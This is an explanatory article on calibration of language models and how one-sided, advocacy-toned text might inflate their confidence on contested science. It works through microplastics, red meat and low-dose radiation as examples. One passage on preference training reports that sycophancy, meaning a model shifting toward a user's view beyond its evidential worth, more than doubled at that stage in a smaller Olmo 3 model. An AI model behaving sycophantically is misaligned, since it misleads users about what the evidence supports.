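# How advocacy-toned training text affects a language model's confidence on contested science

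## What calibration means when the science is unsettled

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to answer people. Users ask them about questions that scientists have not settled, such as whether a food preservative causes cancer or a supplement slows memory loss. Much of the writing on these questions comes from people trying to persuade readers. They pick the studies that support their side and leave out most of the qualifications, though what they write is often partly right. An assistant that learns from this advocacy-toned text could pick up its certainty along with its facts. To find out whether that happens, researchers need a standard for how confident the assistant should be, but there is no ready-made standard for open questions.

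### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The developer collects web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. This procedure doesn't mark which sentences are true. A model trained on a thousand pages about a preservative learns how such pages usually continue, including their tone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with an openly documented recipe, describes two more stages, "midtraining" and an extension to longer documents, before any training as an assistant begins.

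Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of a prompt and a response, with the model still predicting the next token. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, the set held about 939,000 prompts. The resulting model follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. Researchers also use fine-tuning to teach content. They can train a model on articles about one subject, question it afterwards, and compare its answers with those of a copy without that training.

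Preference training rewards the answers that a judge prefers. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that second model. Direct preference optimisation drops the second model and trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The judge need not be human, and some pairs are made without one. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's developers made 125,000 pairs by taking the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. Neither method requires anyone to check whether an answer's confidence fits the evidence, so preference training can strengthen whatever tone the preferred answers have. It can also strengthen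 sycophancy, which means shifting towards a user's view by more than that view is worth as evidence. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, sycophantic agreement more than doubled at this stage. Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks each answer, as it can for a sum, but no such rule exists for open scientific questions.

### Measuring calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) state in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a language model is calibrated if a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers and can't be judged from a single answer. It is also separate from accuracy. A model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time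 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers are correct.

Suppose a model says 90% for each of ten claims, and six turn out to be true. Its average confidence is 0.90, the share of true claims is 0.60, and the gap of 0.30 measures its overconfidence. Real answers come with many different confidence levels, so researchers often compute the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap within each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

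$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. All ten claims fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, works claim by claim. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

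$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is zero. In the example, each true claim contributes $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each false one contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$. If the model had assigned 60% to every claim, each true claim would have contributed 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

The improvement is no accident of the numbers. Let $q$ be the model's credence in a claim, meaning the probability it gives to the claim being true, and let $p$ be the number it reports. If the claim is true with probability $q$, the expected score is

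$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The reported number doesn't affect the last term. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when the report matches the credence and grows as the report moves away from it in either direction, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its actual credence. (In the ten-claim example, the difference between 0.33 and 0.24 is exactly $(0.9-0.6)^2$.) Statisticians call a rule with this feature a proper scoring rule, and researchers use such rules as training rewards for the same reason. Some natural-looking rules lack this feature. If the penalty were the plain distance between $p$ and $y$, a model with a credence of 60% could lower its expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.40 by reporting 100% instead of 60%.

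Saying 60% about everything is still not much use to a reader. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero while giving right and wrong answers the same score. Suppose the model had instead said 80% for five of the claims, four of them true, and 40% for the other five, two of them true. The ECE would again be zero, but the Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.20, because the model gave higher confidence to the group with more true claims. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) show that the ECE can also look good when a model reports nearly the same high confidence for every answer and happens to be accurate overall, even if its confidence carries no information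 about individual answers.

A model can be accurate and still poorly calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a probability with each answer. Guessing at random and reporting 25% each time gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, some despite reasonable accuracy.

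### Three things that "confidence" can mean

These calculations take the model's confidence as given, but the phrase can refer to three quantities, which can differ. The first is the probability inside the model, which a researcher with access can measure. On a multiple-choice question, this could be the probability that the next token is "B". The second is the number the model outputs when asked for its confidence. The third is the certainty conveyed by its wording, through hedges such as "may", which weaken a claim, and boosters such as "proves", which strengthen it. Most users never see the internal probability, only the expressed confidence, which is the certainty they take from an answer's numbers or wording.

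Assistant training can distort a model's internal probabilities. Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 openly available models on science and mathematics questions and found that instruction-tuned versions tended to put nearly all the probability on one option where the pretrained versions had spread it out. The tuned models' stated confidence bore no meaningful relation to whether their answers were right. How often a model reached the same answer over repeated attempts was a better guide. But in a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the best commercial models' stated probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well.

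A model's wording can also fail to match the confidence it states as a number. For *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements, explain each verdict and score its own certainty. They trained a separate model to rate how assertive the explanations sounded. The correlation between certainty and assertiveness was only 0.3. It was about 0.05 in a smaller set that 467 Americans also rated, but 0.3 is the fairer figure because the researchers had rewritten explanations in the smaller set to sound more or less assertive. They call the certainty score "internal", but it is a number GPT-4 stated, which they then adjusted against known answers. The result therefore describes the gap between the stated number and the wording, and doesn't cover token probabilities.

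Words for uncertainty convert only roughly into numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. One-sided training text could teach a model to write "proves" without changing the probabilities it assigns. It could also make the model surer of a claim while its habits as an assistant keep the wording mild. An experiment that measures only wording or only probabilities would miss one of these changes.

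### An open question has no answer key

Calculating either the ECE or the Brier score requires labelling each claim as true (1) or false (0). Suppose the claim is that a certain preservative causes cancer in people. Two laboratories have independently found malignant tumours in rats given large doses. One study of people found more cancer among those who ate the most preservative, but these people also smoked more. Nobody can yet label the claim true or false on this evidence.

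The claim "This preservative is a proven cancer danger" is partly warranted, so a single true-or-false label would fit it badly. It combines a well-supported component (large doses give rats tumours) with a poorly supported one (the amounts in food give people cancer). A model can be well calibrated on one component and very overconfident about the other, and a single score for the whole claim would hide this difference.

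An older puzzle is what 60% could mean here. Ulmer and colleagues explain that, on the frequentist view, a probability is how often something happens over repeated trials. The preservative either causes cancer or does not, so 60% does not fit that definition. The Bayesian view treats a probability as a degree of belief, which makes 60% a sensible answer. But researchers cannot check a degree of belief about one unsettled question by counting, so they have to substitute something for the missing answer. They have three main options.

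Later resolution means recording the model's probabilities now and scoring them once the science settles. Weather forecasts are scored this way. Of the three, only later resolution compares the model's probabilities with the truth, but it is very slow for contested science. The questions that settle within a few years may also be easier than the rest, which would make the sample unrepresentative. Using questions that settled long ago avoids the delay only if the model's training text ends before the answers were known.

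When the truth of a claim is unsettled, a model's confidence can be compared with a scientific body's rating of how strong the evidence is. Thousands of claims have such ratings, and Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) used two collections of them as a stand-in answer key in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. However, a model that matches the experts also matches their mistakes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change warns its own authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it.

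Coherent updating can be tested without knowing whether the claim is true. The researcher gives the model a piece of evidence and checks whether its probability moves as far as the evidence warrants. Under Bayes' theorem, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A model that starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and is given a result three times likelier if the claim is true should move to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If it jumps to 95%, it has overreacted, even if the claim about the preservative is true. A coherent model also never gives the whole bundle of claims a higher probability than the least likely claim in it. This standard has two weaknesses. A model can meet it while starting from an absurd probability, and someone has to judge the likelihood ratio.

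Coherent updating seems, in principle, the best standard for judging the effect of advocacy-toned text. Text that adds insistence but no evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change a model's credence. But expert grades are far easier to use at scale, so it is important to know what they measure.

### What the expert scales grade

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses separate scales for confidence and likelihood. The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) tells authors to choose a level based on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). It adds that confidence "should not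 be interpreted probabilistically". Probabilities belong to the likelihood scale, on which "likely" means 66–100% and "very likely" means 90–100%. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A researcher who scores a model's answers by treating "medium confidence" as 50% is therefore using a number the IPCC did not provide.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, sorts substances, occupations and other exposures by the evidence that they can cause cancer. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) sets out four groups:

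- Group 1, carcinogenic (cancer-causing) to humans
- Group 2A, probably carcinogenic to humans
- Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic to humans
- Group 3, not classifiable

The expert panel weighs studies of people, studies of animals, and evidence on the biological mechanism. Sufficient evidence in people is enough for Group 1. Group 2A generally requires two weaker findings, at least one of them from exposed people or human cells, and Group 2B requires one. "Probably" (2A) means stronger evidence than "possibly" (2B), but neither word stands for a numerical probability. Group 3 often means that too little research has been done, and it is not a finding of safety.

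IARC's groups grade the evidence for hazard, which is whether an exposure can cause cancer at all. They do not grade risk, which is the chance that it will at a given level of exposure. Two agents can share Group 1 even if one causes far more cancers than the other. The hypothetical preservative would probably be placed in Group 2A, since two independent rat studies can count as sufficient evidence in animals and a human study that cannot rule out smoking as the cause can count as limited evidence in humans. A campaigner could then accurately write that the world's leading cancer agency calls it "probably carcinogenic", and readers would very likely take that as a statement about their own chances of cancer.

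Many medical guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines this as certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels then lower the rating for faults such as bias, imprecise estimates or inconsistent results. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* records criticism of starting randomised trials above observational studies.

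A panel's certainty rating can depend on the threshold it chooses. In one review of trials, corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. A panel asking whether the drugs prevent any deaths has no reason to lower its certainty for imprecision, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. If the panel asks instead whether they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000, it lowers the rating because the interval extends below 10. The same trials can therefore receive two different grades, so a test of a language model must use the exact claim that the panel graded.

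GRADE is the most helpful of these scales for judging wording, because it ties each level of certainty to specific phrases. At high certainty a treatment "improves" an outcome, at moderate it "likely improves" it, at low it "may improve" it, and at very low the panel is "very uncertain". *A First Guideline on the Use of Pharmacogenetics in Clinical Psychiatric Practice* reproduces an older version of the levels, in which high meant that further research was very unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and low meant that it was likely to change the estimate itself. Grades defined this way are forecasts, so they can be scored once the further research is done.

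Under GRADE's rules for treatments, the preservative's one observational study would start at low certainty, and the smoking problem could lower it further. Evidence that IARC labels "probably carcinogenic" might be rated "may increase cancer" or "very uncertain" under GRADE. These ratings don't contradict each other, because the two systems grade different claims by different rules, but it follows that no single rule converts expert labels into percentages. Researchers can use the IPCC and IARC labels to check whether a model is more confident where the evidence is stronger, but not to show that its 85% should have been 70%.

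### What counts as advocacy tone

Advocacy-toned text is written to win agreement. It presents evidence selected to support one side, with few qualifications. Ulmer and colleagues describe how a speaker may strengthen a statement to persuade, or choose whichever message will have the desired effect on the listener, which can include overstating confidence. An advocate for banning the preservative might write, "Rats fed this chemical grew tumours, and the people who eat the most of it get more cancer. How much more proof do we need?"

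Both reported findings are accurate, but the passage misleads by leaving out the dose and the smokers, and by closing with a question that treats the matter as proved. Advocacy can include falsehoods, but an experiment that trains a model on false statements tests something else.

Selective coverage can also occur without advocacy. A toxicologist may review only the rat studies, say so in the title, and report every dose. If the training data contains fifty such reviews and one study of people, its coverage is lopsided.

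Confidence can also be a matter of style, such as how few hedges a writer uses. "Smoking causes lung cancer" needs no hedge. The guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues allows authors to state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, where the evidence is overwhelming. A program that counted hedges and boosters would therefore confuse textbooks with advocacy pamphlets. Anyone who rates tone has to know the evidence for a sentence to judge whether it is overconfident.

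The omissions make the effect of advocacy tone hard to isolate. A model trained on text that leaves out the smokers could become more confident simply because it lacks that information, without any error in reasoning. A clean experiment would write up the same findings, caveats included, as both an even account and a case for one side. It would then train a copy of the same model on each version and compare the two copies' internal probabilities, stated numbers and wording on the open question. No published study appears to have done this, so what is known about the effect of tone is inferred from experiments that also changed something else.

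## Three disputed health questions and how they are written about

The most useful questions for an experiment on tone are real ones that scientists have only partly settled, because a one-sided writer can then be right about one part and wrong about another. Microplastics in the human body, red and processed meat, and low doses of ionising radiation are three such questions. The table breaks each into five components.

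| | Microplastics | Red and processed meat | Low-dose radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the exposure real? | Yes, through food, water and air | Yes | Yes, everyone receives some from nature |
| How much? | Very uncertain, above all inside the body | Roughly known, from what people say they eat | Well known, especially for workers who wear dose meters |
| By what mechanism? | Inflammation and other damage in animals and cells, at doses that may not match human exposure | Several plausible routes to bowel cancer | DNA damage, with a dispute about how well repair copes at low doses |
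| Does it harm people? | Unknown, with a few associations | Probably, with stronger evidence for processed meat | Yes at high doses, probably but less certainly at low ones |
| How large is the harm? | Unknown | Small for one person, if meat is the cause | Very small for one person, and possibly zero at the lowest doses |

### Microplastics in the human body

Microplastics are plastic fragments less than 5 mm across, and nanoplastics are smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Both come off bottles, tyres and synthetic clothes. The Skeptic's *How worried should we really be about microplastics?* lists seafood, salt, tap water and household dust among the ways they reach people. Nobody in this dispute doubts that people are exposed, but estimates of the amount vary widely. *The carcinogenic consequences of the plastic pollution crisis* gives a range of 100 mg to more than 5 g of plastic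 swallowed a year.

How much plastic stays in the body is even harder to measure. The most quoted figures come from Matthew Campen's group at the University of New Mexico. Nihart, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains*, tested liver, kidney and brain tissue from autopsies. They digested each sample in potassium hydroxide, spun the remains into a pellet, and analyzed the pellet by pyrolysis–gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. This method heats the pellet until any plastic in it breaks into small molecules, then separates and identifies them. The team calculated the mass of plastic from the quantity of those molecules.

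Brains from 2024 had a median of 4,917 micrograms of plastic per gram of tissue, compared with 3,345 for brains from 2016 and a little over 400 for livers and kidneys from 2024. About three-quarters of the plastic in the brains was polyethylene. In twelve brains from people with dementia, the median was 26,076. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg, so the 2024 figure scales up to nearly 7 g, assuming that one sample from the front of the brain represents the rest. Campen told several news organisations that this was a plastic spoon's worth, according to The Transmitter's *Spoonful of plastics in your brain paper has duplicated images*. The duplicated images probably don't affect the conclusions.

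The main reason to doubt these numbers is that the brain is a fatty organ, and heated fat can break down into the same series of molecules as polyethylene. *Assessing the Efficacy of Pyrolysis–Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry for Nanoplastic and Microplastic Analysis* (Rauert, Charlton and colleagues, 2025), published ten days before the brain study, tested the method on human blood. The researchers reduced the false polyethylene signal but couldn't remove it, and they concluded that the method was not yet suitable for measuring polyethylene or PVC in biological samples.

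Nihart and colleagues acknowledged the problem and said their digestion step was meant to reduce it. But that step worked less well on brain than on the other organs, leaving a pellet of about 41 mg from 500 mg of brain and only 3 mg from the same amount of liver or kidney. They considered this difference consistent with the larger mass of plastic in the brain. By their own figures, though, plastic made up only about 2.5 mg, or 6%, of the brain pellet and about 7% of the liver pellet. If leftover tissue were producing the signal, the plastic reading would also be expected to rise in step with the size of the pellet.

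A formal objection followed in the same journal. Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025), in *Matters arising*, argued that undigested fat probably explained most of the polyethylene, and pointed out that the heavier fragments that would distinguish polyethylene from fat were missing. This is a serious criticism. Some of their other arguments are weaker:

- They wrote that the human brain is about 60% fatty acids, compared with under 5% for liver and kidney. The 60% figure applies to dried brain, and fresh brain is mostly water.
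- They calculated that a gram of brain would have to hold over a thousand trillion plastic flakes, and doubted that there was room. By their own dimensions, those flakes would fill less than 1% of the tissue.
- They suggested that rising obesity, and so fattier brains and livers, could explain the increase since 2016. They did not measure the fat in these samples.

They also complained of missing contamination controls. Nihart and colleagues did test their chemicals and storage fluid for plastic, though this doesn't replace blank samples that go through every step. Contamination is still a poor explanation for readings this high. The 2016 samples had spent seven or eight years in storage and the 2024 samples only a few months, yet the newer ones contained more plastic. A second laboratory got similar results from five of the brains, but it used the same kind of instrument, so its results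 don't answer the objection about fat. Five of the original authors responded in December 2025 in *Reply to: Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain* (Campen, West and colleagues, 2025).

Methods have since improved, but they haven't settled the matter. *Rapid and Sensitive Quantification of Nano- and Microplastics* reports that fats still disturbed the readings for polyethylene, polypropylene and one kind of nylon, even with a more selective instrument. The chemists also found plastic in an enzyme they used to digest tissue. After they filtered the enzyme, their blank samples held 4 to 31 micrograms of plastic, far less than the roughly 2,500 micrograms that Nihart's team reported in each half-gram of brain.

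A newer search program compares the whole pattern of fragments with a reference library. *NIST Polymer Pyrolysis Search* describes a test on protein powder in which an older matching method gave the powder a similarity of 0.513 to polyethylene, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the new program gave it zero. The program's developers had little success reproducing the false signal from fat, and suspect that it depends on how a laboratory sets up its equipment. If they are right, the objection to the brain study may be weaker than it looks.

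Other techniques provide some evidence that plastic reaches the brain. Amato-Lourenço, Dantas and colleagues (2024) used infrared light to identify particles in the olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that handles smell, and found microplastics in 8 of 15 people (*Microplastics in the Olfactory Bulb of the Human Brain*). The amount could still be far below a spoon's weight. A blog post, nightwatchmanalpha's *The Wrong Metric*, describes an April 2026 study of living patients with brain tumours that found about 50 micrograms per gram, a hundredth of what Campen's group found. The post's figure is second-hand and needs checking. BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, reports that experts are divided and calls this kind of measurement "still in its infancy".

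Even less is known about harm. Microplastics cause damage in animals and cell cultures, but at concentrations that may not reflect human exposure. The most striking human evidence is a 2024 study in which patients with plastic in the fatty deposits of their neck arteries later had more heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The study used the same heating technique. Fattier deposits might be more dangerous and more likely to give a false plastic reading, so the link could arise without any harm from plastic. Nihart and colleagues did not assume that plastic causes dementia, because the disease itself shrinks brain tissue and weakens the barrier that keeps particles out.

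The following sentences show how an alarmist, a sceptic and a careful writer might sum all this up.

| Sentence | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist: "There is a spoonful of plastic in your brain, and it is causing dementia." | Researchers did report plastic in brains, and much higher readings in people with dementia. | It treats a disputed estimate as fact, and a difference found in twelve brains as proof of cause. |
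| Dismissive: "The lab mistook fat for plastic, so microplastics are nothing to worry about." | Fat can imitate polyethylene and may have inflated the figures greatly. | Nobody has shown that the whole signal was fat, and a faulty measurement is no evidence of safety. |
| Matched to the evidence: "People take in microplastics, and there is some evidence that they reach the brain, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much or knows whether it harms them." | It is firm about exposure, cautious about the brain, and open about amount and harm. | Nothing important, though it gives a reader no number to remember. |

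### Red and processed meat

Exposure to meat is obvious, and researchers know roughly how much people eat, although they rely on questionnaires and people misremember what they ate. The dispute is over whether observational studies can show that meat harms people.

In October 2015 an IARC panel of 22 scientists put processed meat such as bacon and ham in Group 1 (carcinogenic to humans) because it judged the evidence on bowel cancer in people to be sufficient. It put unprocessed red meat in Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic"). Other differences between people who eat a lot of red meat and people who eat little could still explain the results, but the panel had strong evidence of how red meat could cause cancer. Haem, the iron compound that gives red meat its colour, helps to form substances in the gut that can damage DNA, and cooking at high temperatures creates others.

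The panel estimated that every 50 g of processed meat eaten daily is associated with an 18% higher risk of bowel cancer. If 40 in every 1,000 people would otherwise get the disease during their lives, an 18% increase would raise that to about 47. Smoking is also in Group 1, but it multiplies the risk of lung cancer at least fifteenfold. A headline that puts bacon "in the same category as cigarettes" is therefore very misleading about the danger, even though the category is correct.

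Four years later, NutriRECS, an international research group, published a set of systematic reviews and a guideline in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They asked what would happen if people ate three fewer servings of meat a week. Observational studies pointed to very small reductions in cancer, heart disease and diabetes, but the group rated this evidence as low or very low certainty under GRADE. The few randomised trials, most of which were not designed to test meat, showed little or no effect. Eleven of the 14 panel members voted to suggest that adults keep eating as much meat as they do now, a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence.

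The two bodies' estimates of the association were fairly close, though many readers saw a flat contradiction between them. IARC's panel asked whether meat can cause cancer, while the NutriRECS panel asked whether the likely benefit to one person was large and certain enough to justify advice to eat less. The NutriRECS panel also took into account that many people enjoy meat and don't want to give it up.

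The guideline drew fierce criticism, and some critics asked the journal to hold it back before publication. Nutrition researchers at Harvard argued that GRADE suits drug trials better than diets. No one can run a trial that assigns thousands of people to eat bacon for thirty years, so evidence on food will nearly always be observational and start with a low rating. Scientists established without such trials that smoking causes lung cancer. The critics added that an effect too small to matter to one person can mean many thousands of cases across a country. Defenders replied that evidence does not become more certain because better evidence is impractical, and that people should be told how uncertain it is.

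The smoking comparison is the weakest part of the critics' case, because other habits could explain an 18% increase but are very unlikely to explain a fifteenfold one. The critics' point about population effects is sound. Both sides also accused each other of conflicts of interest. The journal corrected the guideline to disclose that its lead author had a research grant from an agricultural agency at Texas A&M University, and journalists reported that some critics had ties to the food industry too.

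Later work supports a position between the two. In *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Haile and colleagues used a method designed to give a conservative estimate. They found that eating processed meat at common levels was associated with at least a 7% higher risk of bowel cancer and an 11% higher risk of type 2 diabetes, but they rated the evidence at only two stars out of five. A fair summary would be "Processed meat probably raises the risk of bowel cancer slightly." "Bacon causes cancer" leaves out the small size of the increase and the uncertainty about it, while "scientists now say meat is fine" leaves out the increase altogether.

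### Low doses of ionising radiation

Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms, and it can break DNA. Rocks, air and space expose the average person to about 2.4 millisieverts a year, and a CT scan of the abdomen adds roughly 10. Researchers usually call a dose low if it is below 100 milligray. (For X-rays and gamma rays over the whole body, one milligray equals one millisievert.)

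Among survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, cancer becomes more common as the dose rises, and the increase is clear above about 100 milligray. At lower doses, any extra cancers are few compared with the number that would have occurred anyway, so chance can easily hide them. Regulators deal with this gap by using the linear no-threshold model, or LNT, which extends the straight line from higher doses down to zero:

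$$\text{ERR}(D) = \beta D$$

Here $D$ is the dose, ERR is the excess relative rate (the proportional increase in cancer compared with no dose), and $\beta$ is the slope. The model's two assumptions are that halving the dose halves the extra risk and that no dose above zero is free of risk.

The best direct test comes from INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in France, the United Kingdom and the United States whose employers recorded their radiation doses over many years. In 2023 David Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on 309,932 workers, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood and related tissues). The death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray (90% confidence interval 27% to 77%). At that rate, a total dose of 20 milligray would raise a worker's death rate from solid cancer by about 1%. If 200 in every 1,000 workers would otherwise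 die of solid cancer, that dose would add about two deaths.

At doses below 100 milligray, the slope was steeper, at 112% per gray (interval 45% to 180%). The two intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that low doses are more harmful per unit of dose. The result does count against a threshold close to 100 milligray, but a threshold at a few milligray would be almost impossible to detect, even in a study this large. The team had no smoking records for most workers, but leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly.

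Opponents of the model argue that cells constantly repair DNA, and that a small dose spread over years may never overwhelm this repair. Some experiments show that a small dose prepares cells to cope with a larger one. The French Academy of Sciences and Academy of Medicine made a similar case in 2005. Opponents also cite a study of about 70,000 people in Kerala, India, where the sand is naturally radioactive, which found no excess of cancer. Its margin of error overlaps with that of INWORKS, so the two results don't really conflict. Opponents also argue that fear of tiny doses can itself do harm, as when the evacuation around Fukushima in 2011 contributed to the deaths of many elderly people.

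The biological argument shows that radiation risk could stop being proportional to dose at low doses, but it doesn't show at what dose, or that the risk ever reaches zero. In 2018 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements reviewed 29 studies of people and found that most gave the linear no-threshold model at least some support. The council judged that no alternative was more practical for setting limits, which is a weaker claim than saying the model is true.

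In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, rejected petitions to drop the model. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the commission to reconsider the model, along with the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable", and to issue final revised regulations within 18 months. The order declared that the model lacked a sound scientific basis, which is hard to defend given the INWORKS results. Campaigners on the other side often say science has proved there is no safe dose. They also overstate the evidence, because they present a regulator's assumption as a finding.

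### How qualifications disappear

The brain study shows how a caveat can get lost within months. Nihart and colleagues ended their abstract by calling for a better understanding of exposure and possible health effects. The next month, *Scientists issue dire warning* (Dolan, 2025) reported on the same paper. In May 2025, the review *A novel risk factor for dementia* described the people without dementia as "age-matched" and the difference as one that remained after adjustment for other factors. Nihart's team had reported a simple statistical test between groups and warned against inferring a cause.

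The wording of the spoon claim also changed. It was at first hedged with "may", as in Kuta (2025), *The Human Brain May Contain as Much as a Spoon's Worth*. By May 2026 the claim had reached the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. IFLScience asked experts about his version in *RFK Jr Says You Have A Spoonful Of Plastic In Your Brain* (2026), whose full headline includes a question about whether the claim is true. In Kennedy's version, as the headline reports it, the "may" was gone and the weight of a plastic spoon had become a spoonful. That same month, well after the formal objection, the Perspective *The human microplastic burden and brain health* called the spoon "more than rhetoric" and "a measurement".

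In *The Real Microplastics Problem Isn’t in Your Brain*, Flam asks whether scientists, journals and journalists should be less critical of extraordinary results if exaggeration draws attention to a real problem. One objector to the brain study thinks this would backfire. In *When it comes to microplastics and human health*, Lynch warns that hyperbole makes it easier for vested interests to dismiss valid concerns too.

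Some caveats are lost within scientific papers, before a journalist or campaigner sees them. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly articles from eight journals stated their main results in the abstract, discussion and conclusions. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion, where authors usually explain their limitations. The other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, showed little difference between sections. All eight came from one publisher, and no human raters checked the scores. Thelwall thought human checks were unnecessary because he wanted to know how a model would read the text. Abstracts are free to read far more often than full papers, so a model may be given the stronger version of a claim without the discussion that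 qualifies it.

Hedges also seem to be getting rarer. Yao and colleagues, cited by Thelwall, studied 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* and found that hedging declined between 1997 and 2021. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) compared 16,754 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 28,192 from after it. Hedging was 23% lower in the later group, and they suggest that chatbots are making scientific prose more confident. Some of the drop could also reflect a different mix of papers, since the earlier ones came from two conferences and the later ones from four. The decline in *Science* had begun long before ChatGPT was released.

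*Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analyzed over 2 million Twitter messages about research findings, using a program to score how uncertain each one sounded. People shared the more uncertain messages less. Because popular accounts might write more confidently, the researchers also separated differences between users from differences among each user's own messages. They found the same pattern in a follow-up experiment that showed people confident and uncertain messages written by a language model.

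One of the messages that scored as very certain said that 99.4% of participants in an Indian study still had a good immune response a year after a vaccine booster, and that the study "proves" nobody needs another. The first claim may well be accurate, but the second also depends on how well that response prevents illness, which the message did not mention.

A writer can also overstate a finding without a word as strong as "proves" by using a generic. A generic is a statement about a whole category without "some", "most" or a number, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". It leaves out which patients took part, how long they took the drug, and how many of them benefited. Exceptions don't refute it either. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true even though the great majority of mosquitoes don't. A generic can therefore be defensible in the narrow sense its author intended but badly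 mislead readers who take it more broadly.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether people read these sentences differently. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote generic, past-tense and hedged versions of each. They asked 432 people how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Members of the public judged the generics to be broader and more credible than most scientists did, and chatbots rated them higher still. The sentence "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore convey a stronger claim to the public than to scientists.

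"Microplastics build up in the brain", "processed meat causes cancer" and "radiation causes cancer" are all generics. Each leaves out the amount, which is a large part of the dispute.

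## How one-sided text could change a model's confidence

Suppose scientists have now run twenty studies of whether the preservative harms people, and that twelve found harm and eight found none. No single study is decisive. Each has a 60% chance of a positive result if the harm is real and a 40% chance if it isn't. A positive result is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the harm is real, and a null result (one that finds no harm) is 1.5 times as likely if it isn't. A reader who starts from even odds and updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each positive and divides them by 1.5 for each null:

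$$\text{odds} = \frac{1.5^{12}}{1.5^{8}} = 1.5^{4} \approx 5.1$$

If the twenty studies are independent, someone who has read them all should be 84% confident (odds of 5.1 to 1).

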